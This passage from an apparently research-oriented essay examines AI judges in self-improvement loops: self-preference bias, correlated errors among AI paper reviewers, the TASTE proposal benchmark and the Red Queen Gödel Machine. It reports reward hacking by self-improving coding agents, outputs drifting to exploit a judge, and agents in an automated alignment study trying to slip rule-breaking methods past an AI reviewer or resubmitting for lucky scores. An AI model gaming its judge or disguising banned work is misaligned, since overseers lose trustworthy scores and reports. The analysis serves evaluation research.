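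They then labelled the choices "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The first label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the second, regardless of the choice's true source. Most judges both raised their scores for the first label and lowered them for the second.

Ansari and colleagues found the reverse. When they showed the judges the name of the model behind each answer, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. The results differ possibly because a judge learns less from a product name than from the words "your own", since a model may not know what its developer calls it. The tasks also differed, as Chae and colleagues' judges rated one item at a time and Ansari and colleagues' judges ranked eight side by side. In either case, hiding the names leaves most of the bias in place when the judge can read the text.

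The evidence favours wording as the main cause of self-preference, although the paraphrasing result suggests that content also plays a part. Labels are a separate and avoidable cause. The bias was strong when judges read text that models had written and disappeared when they rated choices that models had made from a common list. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't be an important cause, because each model's choices followed a recognisable pattern that should have been familiar to it. But a pattern of choices is a much weaker signal than a page of familiar prose.

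### What the bias does inside a loop

Suppose GPT-5.6 Terra judges successive versions of a system built on Terra and ranks every version two places too high. Because this bias is constant, it cancels when the loop compares one version with the next. It distorts only comparisons with systems built on other models, so the developer might wrongly announce that the system has overtaken a competitor's, even if every improvement in the log is real.

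A loop that can change the model inside the system is more exposed to the judge's family preference. If it swaps in a model from the judge's family, Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that the system's win rate against other systems could rise by three to eight points with no gain in quality. This can happen only once, because after the swap the system already benefits from the preference. But when real improvements add a point or two each, the swap could be the largest gain in the log.

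Self-preference can create false progress round after round only if the outputs keep drifting towards what the judge favours. This could plausibly happen through predictable wording. Among equally good answers, the judge would tend to choose the one most predictable to it, and training would make such answers more common. The drift would eventually stop, because no token can have a probability above 1.

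The bias may also depend on the policy's starting point. A policy from another family can move a long way towards the judge's style, but one that starts as a copy of the judge already writes that way. Training could just as easily move the copy away from that style, which would shrink the bias.

There is little direct evidence on which of these happens. Zhong (2026) ran the closest experiment, described in the post *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* as mostly a toy project. A small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and rated each answer from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. Those ratings were the reward in 600 steps of GRPO. The rating replies themselves were rewarded only for giving a valid number, so training did not directly push the model to rate generously.

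All 60 runs began with the same model and prompts, in the same order, but they drifted in different directions. Some models claimed to have feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. One learned to say that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. The model's own ratings therefore didn't lead it to any single style. But the judge was changing along with the policy, and Zhong's results don't include an independent measure of quality, so they can't show how much of the drift was false progress or whether self-preference caused it.

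In Zhou's mathematics experiment, answers drifted towards what a frozen judge accepts, but judges from other model families wrongly accepted them too. Most of that drift was probably towards wording that convinces judges in general, which can happen without self-preference. Chae and colleagues also cite earlier work by Xu and colleagues in which self-preference grew as models repeatedly revised their own answers. Labels may contribute to that growth, since the judge is often told during such revision that the text is its own.

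A more direct test would repeat Ansari and colleagues' comparison in every round, with the fixed judge and several unrelated judges ranking the same outputs. If the rank bias grew, the outputs would be drifting towards the fixed judge's preferences. The test would also need a second loop that uses the same judge to train a policy from another family. If the bias grew just as much in that loop, the cause would be ordinary exploitation of the judge's errors, and using a judge from the policy's own family would not make the problem worse.

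## AI judges of research papers and safety proposals

Research has no answer key, and a rubric can't list in advance what would make a new result important, so scientific conferences rely on several people's judgment. A few reviewers score each submission and list its weaknesses, the authors reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair decides whether to accept it. A panel of AI models from different developers could in principle do the same job, if each model caught what the others overlooked.

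In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025, and compared the results with the original human reviews. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human reviewer's did. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

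### Why eight reviewers can count as three

Suppose each reviewer's score differs from a paper's true merit by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation $\rho$. The average of $k$ scores then has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k}.$$

With independent errors this is $\sigma^2/k$, so a panel with correlated errors is worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

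independent reviewers. If $\rho = 0.3$, eight reviewers are worth $8/3.1 \approx 2.6$, and no number of extra reviewers can raise the figure above $1/\rho \approx 3.3$. For Kohli's nine judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, the formula gives 2.2, in line with the two effective votes in that paper's title.

People's errors are correlated too, so a comparison with human reviewers has to allow for both correlations. Wei and colleagues found that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 among people and 0.3 among models, and that every reviewer, human or model, has the same error variance, $\sigma^2$. The average of eight models' scores then has an error variance of $3.1\sigma^2/8 \approx 0.39\sigma^2$, and the average of three people's scores has $1.2\sigma^2/3 = 0.40\sigma^2$. If the models' correlation is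 0.4, the average of eight models is as accurate as the average of 2.4 people. These correlations are invented, but they show that the study's two findings are compatible.

Errors may not become less correlated as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

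### What the reviewers overlook together

Pooling works much better when the task is to find planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and found that combining several models raised the share caught to 83.3%, 11.7 percentage points above the best single model.

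One reason for the different results is that a panel finds an error if any member reports it, while an average score needs most members to be roughly right. The kind of weakness matters too. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A reviewer can spot a wrong number by reading the page it is on, but has to know what a good paper would contain to notice a missing control. Many weaknesses that human reviewers raise are probably omissions too.

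AI reviewers can differ widely in strictness and still overlook the same flaws, so their disagreement doesn't show that their blind spots are independent. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found wide differences among four models given 200 articles already published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them, and the share of planted flaws they caught ranged from 17% to 60.5%.

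*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) explains how overlap between reviewers can reveal how much they missed, and why shared blind spots distort the estimate. In its example, three AI reviewers each nominate papers that they think deserve acceptance, and human experts then confirm 120 of the nominations. Among the confirmed papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate, reviewer 1 alone found 30, reviewer 2 alone found 30, and both found 6. If reviewers 1 and 2 work independently, the number of good papers that all three missed is about

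$$\frac{30 \times 30}{6} = 150.$$

If the two tend to find the same papers, the overlap of 6 is larger than chance would produce, and the panel missed more than 150 good papers. In that case, it found at most $120/270 = 44\%$ of the good papers. An audit of the papers that nobody nominated would give a better estimate, but it requires human experts.

### When reviewers read one another's reviews

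Conference reviewers discuss a paper partly to correct each other. When the models in Wei and colleagues' study read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes. Their agreement after discussion is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A loop that accepts a paper once its AI reviewers agree could accept more papers after a discussion without choosing better ones.

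Nine models also took the area chair's role. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because the real chairs had read the same human reviews before deciding.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models, instructions that discouraged conformity, and pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

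### How good human reviews are as a standard

Human reviewers disagree with each other and miss major errors, so their scores are a noisy standard. The study's main comparison estimates how many people it would take to predict other reviewers' scores as well as the AI panel does. This handles the noise reasonably well, because noise in those scores limits both the people and the panel. But it can't correct for errors that human reviewers share. If people undervalue a certain kind of paper and the models don't, the models score worse for being right.

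The figure for missed weaknesses is harder to interpret because it leaves out valid problems that only the models raised, and because a single human reviewer would also miss much of what other reviewers say. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that a GPT model's review covered more of the concerns raised by people than one human review did, mainly because it raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 for the human review. After an adjustment for length, the two were about equal.

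King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts by every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one of those measures was ChatGPT's opinion of reviews written by Claude, and that the former editors who compared the reviews had not read the papers closely. Li also discusses a survey of authors at a large AI conference, who preferred AI reviews in more categories than they preferred human ones, but named weak big-picture judgment, nitpicking and verbosity as the AI reviews' main faults. A judge with those faults could be very useful to an author who wants a list of things to check, but a poor guide to which research is worth doing.

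### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) aims to measure the ability to choose research directions in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Some disagreements were easy to resolve, such as the 17% in which one person had misread the proposal. But 23% came from different expectations about what an experiment would find, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

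Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the clear cases, in which a researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers, who had not taken part in that discussion, scored the same proposal higher 77% of the time.

The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Two of their biases would matter in a loop. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, or about three pairs. An agent trained against such a judge could learn to echo the question instead of improving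 the experiment.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5's 60% is at the edge of that range, and if 19 models all guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about half the time. The evidence that Fable 5 does better than guessing is a little stronger than this suggests, because its score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% to 60% on pairs and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. The lowest score, about 41%, is also within the range for guessing, so it doesn't show that any model judges worse than chance.

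The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the researchers were probably better by 4 to 30 points. The true margin of error is wider because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals. The test is too small to rank the models, but it does show that most of them fall well short of 77%.

It is less clear how much weight the experts' preferences deserve. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* points out that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. With more time, the experts and Fable 5 might both answer differently.

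The way the proposals were selected may also have made the test harder for models. Before any researcher saw the proposals, graders running on Opus 4.6 had picked the best over several rounds, and they would already have removed most of those with flaws that a model can recognise. The researchers still found differences of two or more points out of five among the remaining proposals, so in their view large differences in quality had survived the AI selection.

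### Safety research with a measurable target

Chen Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a safety task with a measurable outcome. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared their results.

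Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Some used fixed rules, some had an AI judge grade free-form answers, and some graded longer interactions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{optimum}-\text{baseline}}.$$

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so exploiting one scorer's errors is not enough. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's performance on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

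The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on and saw a score for each one after every attempt, but never saw the test questions. They submitted a trained model, and a separate program evaluated it. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which the agents' instructions never mentioned and the operating system prevented them from accessing.

The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark in all ten cases. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it further. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly appeared in Petri too, an auditing tool in which one AI model draws the target into difficult situations over several turns and another scores the conversation. Nobody had used Petri to select these methods, but its scorer is also an AI judge and could share errors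 with the judges behind some of the benchmarks.

The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered. When the agents optimised only one, the improvement did not generalise, as we would expect if much of the gain was specific to that benchmark.

The best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that had a human proposal. The comparison favours the agents, because each person submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is better evidence that testing many ideas against good measurements works than that the agents have good research taste.

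A later experiment in the same paper is closer to the fixed-judge case. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, using Petri scores to guide its search. The trained model was also evaluated with Petri, scoring 65% compared with 72% for the released model. Some of the gain could therefore be specific to Petri, which is less of a concern in the main experiment.

### Research selected for what AI reviewers like

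Benchmarks exist only for failures that someone already knows how to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that AI can take over tasks scored by an easily checked number, but that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. frmsaul adds that some questions are hard to score this way, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. If developers hand those questions to AI agents as well, an AI judge is the obvious way to select among the results.

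Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe how automated alignment research could go wrong even if no model is trying to sabotage it. The research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't.

The *TASTE* results allow a rough estimate of how much a judge's selection would achieve. If the judge's scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the judge picks the better of two random proposals with probability

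$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of $r \approx 0.31$ between the judge's scores and true quality, and 77% corresponds to $r \approx 0.75$. If an agent writes 20 proposals and keeps the one that the judge scores highest, the winner's score will average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Its true quality will average only $0.31 \times 1.87 = 0.58$ standard deviations above the mean with the weaker judge, and 1.40 with the stronger one. With the weaker judge, about 70% of the apparent gain is judge-specific. Ordinary pairs of proposals are closer in quality than the ones in *TASTE*, so a typical correlation may be lower.

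This estimate assumes that the agent doesn't adapt to the judge, but AI reviewers have recognisable habits that an agent could adapt to. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that human reviewers draw more of their criticisms from a paper's first five pages than AI reviewers do. AI reviewers' criticisms peak well into the appendix and continue past page 30, where people raise almost none. A writer who wanted to satisfy AI reviewers would put more work into the appendix, even if the main argument needed it more.

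No study here selects safety research with an AI judge over many rounds and then checks it against an independent standard, but Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues ran a small, similar experiment. In two extra runs, the agents could use a method only if an AI judge considered it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above those of the human ideas. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two runs can't establish a pattern, but the judge's approval was not enough to predict which method would work. The experiments on AI-written papers in the next section test adaptation to AI reviewers more directly.

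Some agents also tried to get banned methods past an AI reviewer, a copy of Opus 4.8 that had to approve each method's code before training. In 8 of 1,601 attempts, an agent tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules. One planned to imitate a benchmark's format and noted, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Another 26 attempts resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In total, 39 attempts (2.4%) involved cheating. Only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three methods for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported method. The true rate may be higher, because Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on which suspicious cases counted as cheating, and it could have been persuaded by the same arguments that convinced its copies.

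## The Red Queen Gödel Machine and judges that are replaced during the search

When a judge is fixed, the system it scores has unlimited time to find an error it can exploit. A fixed judge can also stop being useful once the system learns to satisfy it, because a judge that passes everything can't show which version is better. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) saw this in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* when they kept one AI reviewer throughout a search for better paper-writing agents. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers it graded to compare the agents.

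The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces the judge during the search, but only with one that does better on labels from outside the loop. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, according to which species have to keep adapting because their competitors are evolving too.

### A forerunner with a fixed benchmark

The Red Queen Gödel Machine builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's original machine with software tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, consisting of a language model and the code around it. In each round, an agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it, while the language model stays the same.

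The new version takes the benchmark and joins an archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, but high scorers with few descendants are more likely to be chosen. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

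The benchmark never changes, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent with a higher score is better at coding, and therefore better at improving itself. Tests are harder to game than an AI judge, but agents can still game them. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports reward hacking in 73.8% of optimisation runs on one coding benchmark and 46.8% on another.

### How the search replaces a judge

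In the Red Queen version, each entry in the archive contains an agent that does the task, such as writing papers, an agent that judges the results, and a "meta-agent" that can edit all the code, including its own. The search then works as follows:

1. It freezes one judge for a period, called an epoch. That judge grades the work of every task agent in the archive.
2. Meanwhile, the meta-agent also produces new versions of the judge. The search tests these challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. The meta-agent never sees the results on these examples.
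3. At the end of the period, the challenger with the best anchor score replaces the judge if it scores higher. A tie keeps the old judge.
4. After a replacement, the search erases every score that depended on the old judge. It keeps the papers or proofs themselves, and the new judge grades them if the search returns to them.

The anchor score penalizes uncertainty. If a judge has been right $S$ times and wrong $F$ times, its score is the 5th percentile of a $\text{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$ distribution, which describes the plausible values of its true accuracy. A challenger that got 9 of 10 examples right scores about 0.64, so it does not replace a current judge that got 80 of 100 right and scores about 0.73.

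The measure matters as well as the labels. Wahi's loop also compared its judge with reference ratings, but it used average error and promoted a judge that had lost its rubric. The anchor for paper reviewers has 50 papers that human reviewers accepted and 50 that they rejected, so a judge that gives every paper the same verdict gets only half right.

Erasure keeps the search from mixing two standards. Without it, a writer that impressed a lenient reviewer could stay ahead of a better one that only a strict reviewer had graded. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a judge was replaced (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above), so the new judge had little influence.

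The judge stays the same within each period, so guarantees for a fixed score can still apply, but they start again each time the judge is replaced. Regrading old work could take a lot of computation, so the search doubles the interval between checkpoints each time. The total number of old scores it might redo is then at most twice the number of evaluations in the whole search.

### How much worse a new judge can be

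Let $Q$ be a judge's true score on the anchor. If the search knows every candidate's score to within $\eta$ and picks the highest estimate, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta.$$

Suppose $\eta = 0.02$. The old judge's true score is 0.80, but the search estimates it at 0.78. A challenger has a true score of 0.765 and an estimate of 0.785, so it replaces the old judge despite being 0.035 worse. A replacement like this can lower the true score by at most 0.04, when the search underrates the old judge and overrates the new one by 0.02 each.

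This loss can be avoided by having every candidate judge every example in the anchor and comparing the exact scores. Each replacement must then raise $Q$. The 5th percentile is a cautious estimate and can be well below the exact score, by about 0.07 in the example with 100 labels, but this difference largely cancels when comparing candidates that have judged equally many examples.

The inequality has the same form as the $\gamma - 2\epsilon$ bound of Cai and colleagues, but it guarantees much less. Their $\epsilon$ covers every output the loop might produce, whereas $\eta$ only measures how precisely the search estimates a judge's score on a fixed list of examples. More testing can make $\eta$ as small as we like, but it shows nothing about outputs that aren't on the list.

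### What confirmed each gain

The baseline keeps the judge fixed and uses the search method from *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do. The table gives the main comparisons by Iacob and colleagues. The proof-grading figures come from a smaller experiment with a different model.

| Task | Fixed judge | Replaced judge | What the result rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
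| Coding (DeepSWE) | 75.0% solved | 82.1% solved | Software tests, 28 new tasks |
| Coding (Polyglot) | 69.9% solved | 71.7% solved | Software tests, 166 new tasks |
| Writing papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four AI reviewers |
| Writing proofs | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three AI graders |
| Reviewing papers | 88% correct | 84% correct | Human decisions, 100 new papers |
| Grading proofs | 65.7% agreement | 67.3% agreement | Human grades, 548 proofs |

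The coding improvements are the best confirmed, but they are small. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the number of tasks solved rose from 21 to 23, based on one search of each kind. On Polyglot, the improvement was about three tasks out of 166, although the search also used fewer tokens.

It is also unclear how much the replaced judge contributed on DeepSWE. Software tests guided both searches, and the Red Queen search added an AI code reviewer. The search replaced this reviewer 11 times, but only three times before it created the winning coder. Every reviewer before the last accepted 82% to 100% of the patches that failed the tests, so Iacob and colleagues conclude that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. They also found that 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the coder and reviewer shared. Working on the reviewer may therefore have improved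 the coder directly, even though the reviewer's verdicts were nearly useless.

A related experiment changed the tasks instead of the judge. Agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and the search added obstacles partway through. On jumping, a task the search never used, the average height was 19% greater than with unchanged tasks. All five searches with changing tasks produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of the five with unchanged tasks. Because a simulator measured these results, they are good evidence that changing the evaluation can help, but not that changing an AI judge helps.

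The gain in paper writing is much larger, but only AI reviewers confirmed it. The 40.5% figure comes from a search that used about five times as many tokens as the baseline. With roughly equal tokens, the Red Queen writer reached 38.8%, so the extra tokens explain little of the difference. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself. Without it, the baseline averages 25.7% and the best writer 43.7%, so the gain doesn't depend on that reviewer.

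However, all four reviewers and the writers run on the same language model, GPT-5.5. The reviewers differ only in their instructions and the code around the model, so they could easily share a weakness that the writers learned to exploit. Zhou's mathematics model fooled even judges from other model families. The reviewers' acceptance rates for the best writer's papers range from 5% to 86%. No human reviewer read any of the papers, so we don't know how much better they really are.

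### Proof graders and their own prover

Human grades do support the proof grader. In the main experiment, it predicted held-out grades more accurately than the baseline's grader and the existing graders did, and the search found it at a third of the baseline's cost. In the smaller experiment, it beat the fixed-judge control by only 1.6 percentage points, and the error margins were wide and overlapped heavily.

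The evidence for the prover is weaker. Three AI graders gave its solutions to 20 olympiad problems marks out of 7, and one of them was the grader from its own search. Without that grader, the average falls from 4.33 to 4.03, which is still above the baseline's 3.60 but slightly below the 4.08 of an existing hand-designed prover.

The number of perfect scores suggests that part of the gain is specific to the judge. During the search, a proof counted as a success only if the frozen grader gave it 7 out of 7. The table shows how many of the 20 proofs received full marks from each grader.

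| Prover | Existing grader | Baseline's grader | Red Queen grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing prover | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Baseline prover | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Best Red Queen prover | 8 | 9 | 12 |

The three graders give the same totals for every prover except the Red Queen prover, which gets its highest total from its own grader. According to the other two graders, the search increased the number of nearly complete proofs but not the number of perfect ones. The Red Queen grader agreed best with human grades on other proofs, so it could be right about these too. Human graders could settle this by marking the few proofs on which the AI graders disagree.

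### Making a reviewer stricter on AI-written papers

The reviewer from the baseline search accepted 45% of human-written papers, but 64% of the baseline writer's papers and 86% of the best Red Queen writer's. Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this with an adversarial step. After each replacement, they collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

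$$Q_P = \tfrac12 p_+ + \tfrac14 p_- + \tfrac14 r_P,$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are its accuracy on papers that people accepted and rejected, and $r_P$ is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of those by the Red Queen writers. It matched human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the best reviewer without this step. Because the held-out set was balanced, these figures imply that it rejected about 19 of the 50 papers that human reviewers had accepted and accepted only about one of the 50 they had rejected. Its acceptance rates for the two kinds of paper became similar partly because it was too strict on the human-written ones.

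Equal acceptance rates also show fairness only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody has checked whether they are. The formula treats every collected AI paper as one that deserved rejection. This assumption may hold for most of them, but human labels confirm the reviewer's accuracy only on human-written papers. The same reviewer accepted 10% of the baseline writer's papers, so its acceptance rates for AI and human papers match for some AI writers but not others.

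### Which winners are comparable

Suppose one writer gets 60% of its papers accepted in the first period, and another gets 45% accepted in the second, after a stricter reviewer has taken over. The second writer may well be better, but we can't tell from the acceptance rates alone, because different reviewers judged the papers.

Iacob and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of winner. Judges and coding agents are scored on the same labels or software tests throughout, so the search can select the best one from the whole run. Paper writers and provers have no such fixed measure, so the search can only select the best one within each period. The researchers compare these winners afterwards using judges that stay fixed.

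Replacing the judge therefore makes the loop's own scores harder to use as a record of progress. One advantage is that developers have to arrange a separate comparison instead of relying on those scores. But here the comparison for papers and proofs also used AI judges.

### What the labels leave open

The anchor measures how well a judge performs on a set of labelled examples. In the paper-writing experiment, these examples are human-written papers. The judge then grades AI-written papers from a search that favours whatever it accepts, and it may be much less accurate on those. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets judges drift, and that even a good one limits them to the distinctions it contains.

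Software tests can show which new patches work, so coding allows a direct check of whether better anchor scores carry over. On 337 patches judged by both the final DeepSWE reviewer and an earlier one, the final reviewer accepted 19% of the failing patches, while the earlier reviewers accepted 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of the working patches, down from 89%. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 64%, up from 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

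The improvement did carry over, but the best reviewer was still wrong about a third of the time. The earlier promotions had also raised the anchor score, from 0.03 to 0.22, without producing a reviewer that could reliably tell good patches from bad ones. In this case, a rising anchor score was a poor guide to when the judge had become useful. The papers can't be checked in the same way because nobody has labelled them.

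### Loops that change the judge without outside labels

Labels are expensive, so other researchers have tried to improve the judge using only data the loop produces. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train three models together. A Challenger writes tasks that the Solver does badly on, the Solver learns to earn higher scores from the Judge, and the Judge then learns from pairs of answers.

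To avoid reinforcing the Judge's own errors, they choose the better answer in each pair based on how the models produced the answers. In half the pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer well. In the other half, an answer the models built by splitting the task into parts counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

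They checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first round, it agreed with 87.9% of the first kind of label but only 21.1% of the second. With equal numbers of each, it agreed with only about 55% of the labels overall. Its agreement with the second kind rose as the Solver improved, passing 50% in the fourth round and later reaching 70% to 80%. So knowing how an answer was produced is not always a reliable substitute for a label.

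Even so, training the Judge helped. A version with a frozen Judge did as well for three rounds but then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. The checkable tasks were scored mostly by answer keys and rules, and the open-ended ones by AI judges that took no part in the training. The trained Judge also got better at choosing a good answer over a bad one when the good one was written more plainly. Its accuracy on such pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on a separate benchmark.

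The system still received some outside information. The Judge began as a reward model already trained on preference data. Chu and colleagues also stopped each run when its benchmark scores began to fall and reported the best version before that point. They therefore used the same benchmarks to select the reported version and to evaluate it.

In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained the judge itself, with no human labels in the reward. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion in a rubric, and an up-to-date copy of the same model then graded the judge's reasoning. In the first version, both gave yes-or-no verdicts. The model learned to say "yes" more often in both roles, which raised the reward from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 0.73. When the copy gave a single mark from 0 to 4, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.79 along with the reward.

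This improvement didn't last either. The table tracks a judge built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first row covers difficult criteria on 100 prompts with human-verified labels.

| Measure | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on difficult criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on all criteria, same prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Agreement with doctors (HealthBench) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
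| Correlation with human ratings of summaries | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Between steps 130 and 200, the judge got better on the difficult criteria and worse on everything else. A replacement rule that used only those criteria as its anchor would have promoted the worse judge, even with human-verified labels. The Red Queen design has the same gap.

Liu and colleagues avoided this by also measuring how accurately the copy graded the judge's reasoning. If $A$ is the judge's accuracy and $e$ is the copy's average error as a fraction of the scale, they stop near the peak of

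$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}.$$

From step 130 to step 200, $V$ fell from about 0.74 to 0.70 because the copy's errors grew. The human labels never entered the reward, but deciding when to stop the loop still required them. As a similar precaution, *ImageRSI* (2026) retrains its judge of generated images between rounds on another model's annotations and doesn't treat the judge's own acceptances as correct.

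### A model small enough to measure exactly

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) describes a toy model in which, unlike in these experiments, true quality can be measured for every possible output. The policy writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are only 4,096 possible outputs, each with a known quality. The judge is a small network whose scores partly agree with the true quality at the start, and it keeps learning from the policy's outputs.

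In the basic loop, quality rose in the first round and then almost stopped improving, but the judge's score for the policy kept rising. The policy settled on a narrow set of outputs, and the judge, which learned only from those outputs, became less accurate overall. The table gives averages at the end of training.

| Version of the loop | True quality | Judge's rank correlation with true quality |
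|---|---|---|
| Judge learns after every policy update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Several judges averaged | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge learns after every 10 policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| Same, with corrections from a few true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Judge continually corrected with true labels | 2.214 | 0.993 |

Letting the judge change freely was no better than freezing it. Changing it slowly helped considerably, even without labels, and labels for 5% of the outputs added a little more. The last version is an upper limit, not a practical method, but it shows that the policy could have kept improving with a better judge.

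The Red Queen search has both features that helped here, since it freezes the judge for long periods and uses outside labels to choose the next one. But Sarr notes that the toy model has no language or prompts, so it can't show how often a real judge should change or how many labels would be enough.

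## How an independent check separates real gains from judge-specific ones

Outside toy models like Sarr's, where a researcher can look up the true quality of every output, developers have to estimate real gains from a sample. An independent check does this by scoring the first and last versions of a system on tasks the loop never used for selection, with a grader that does not share the judge's systematic errors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this check an audit and use two simple models to show why it needs both new tasks and a different grader.

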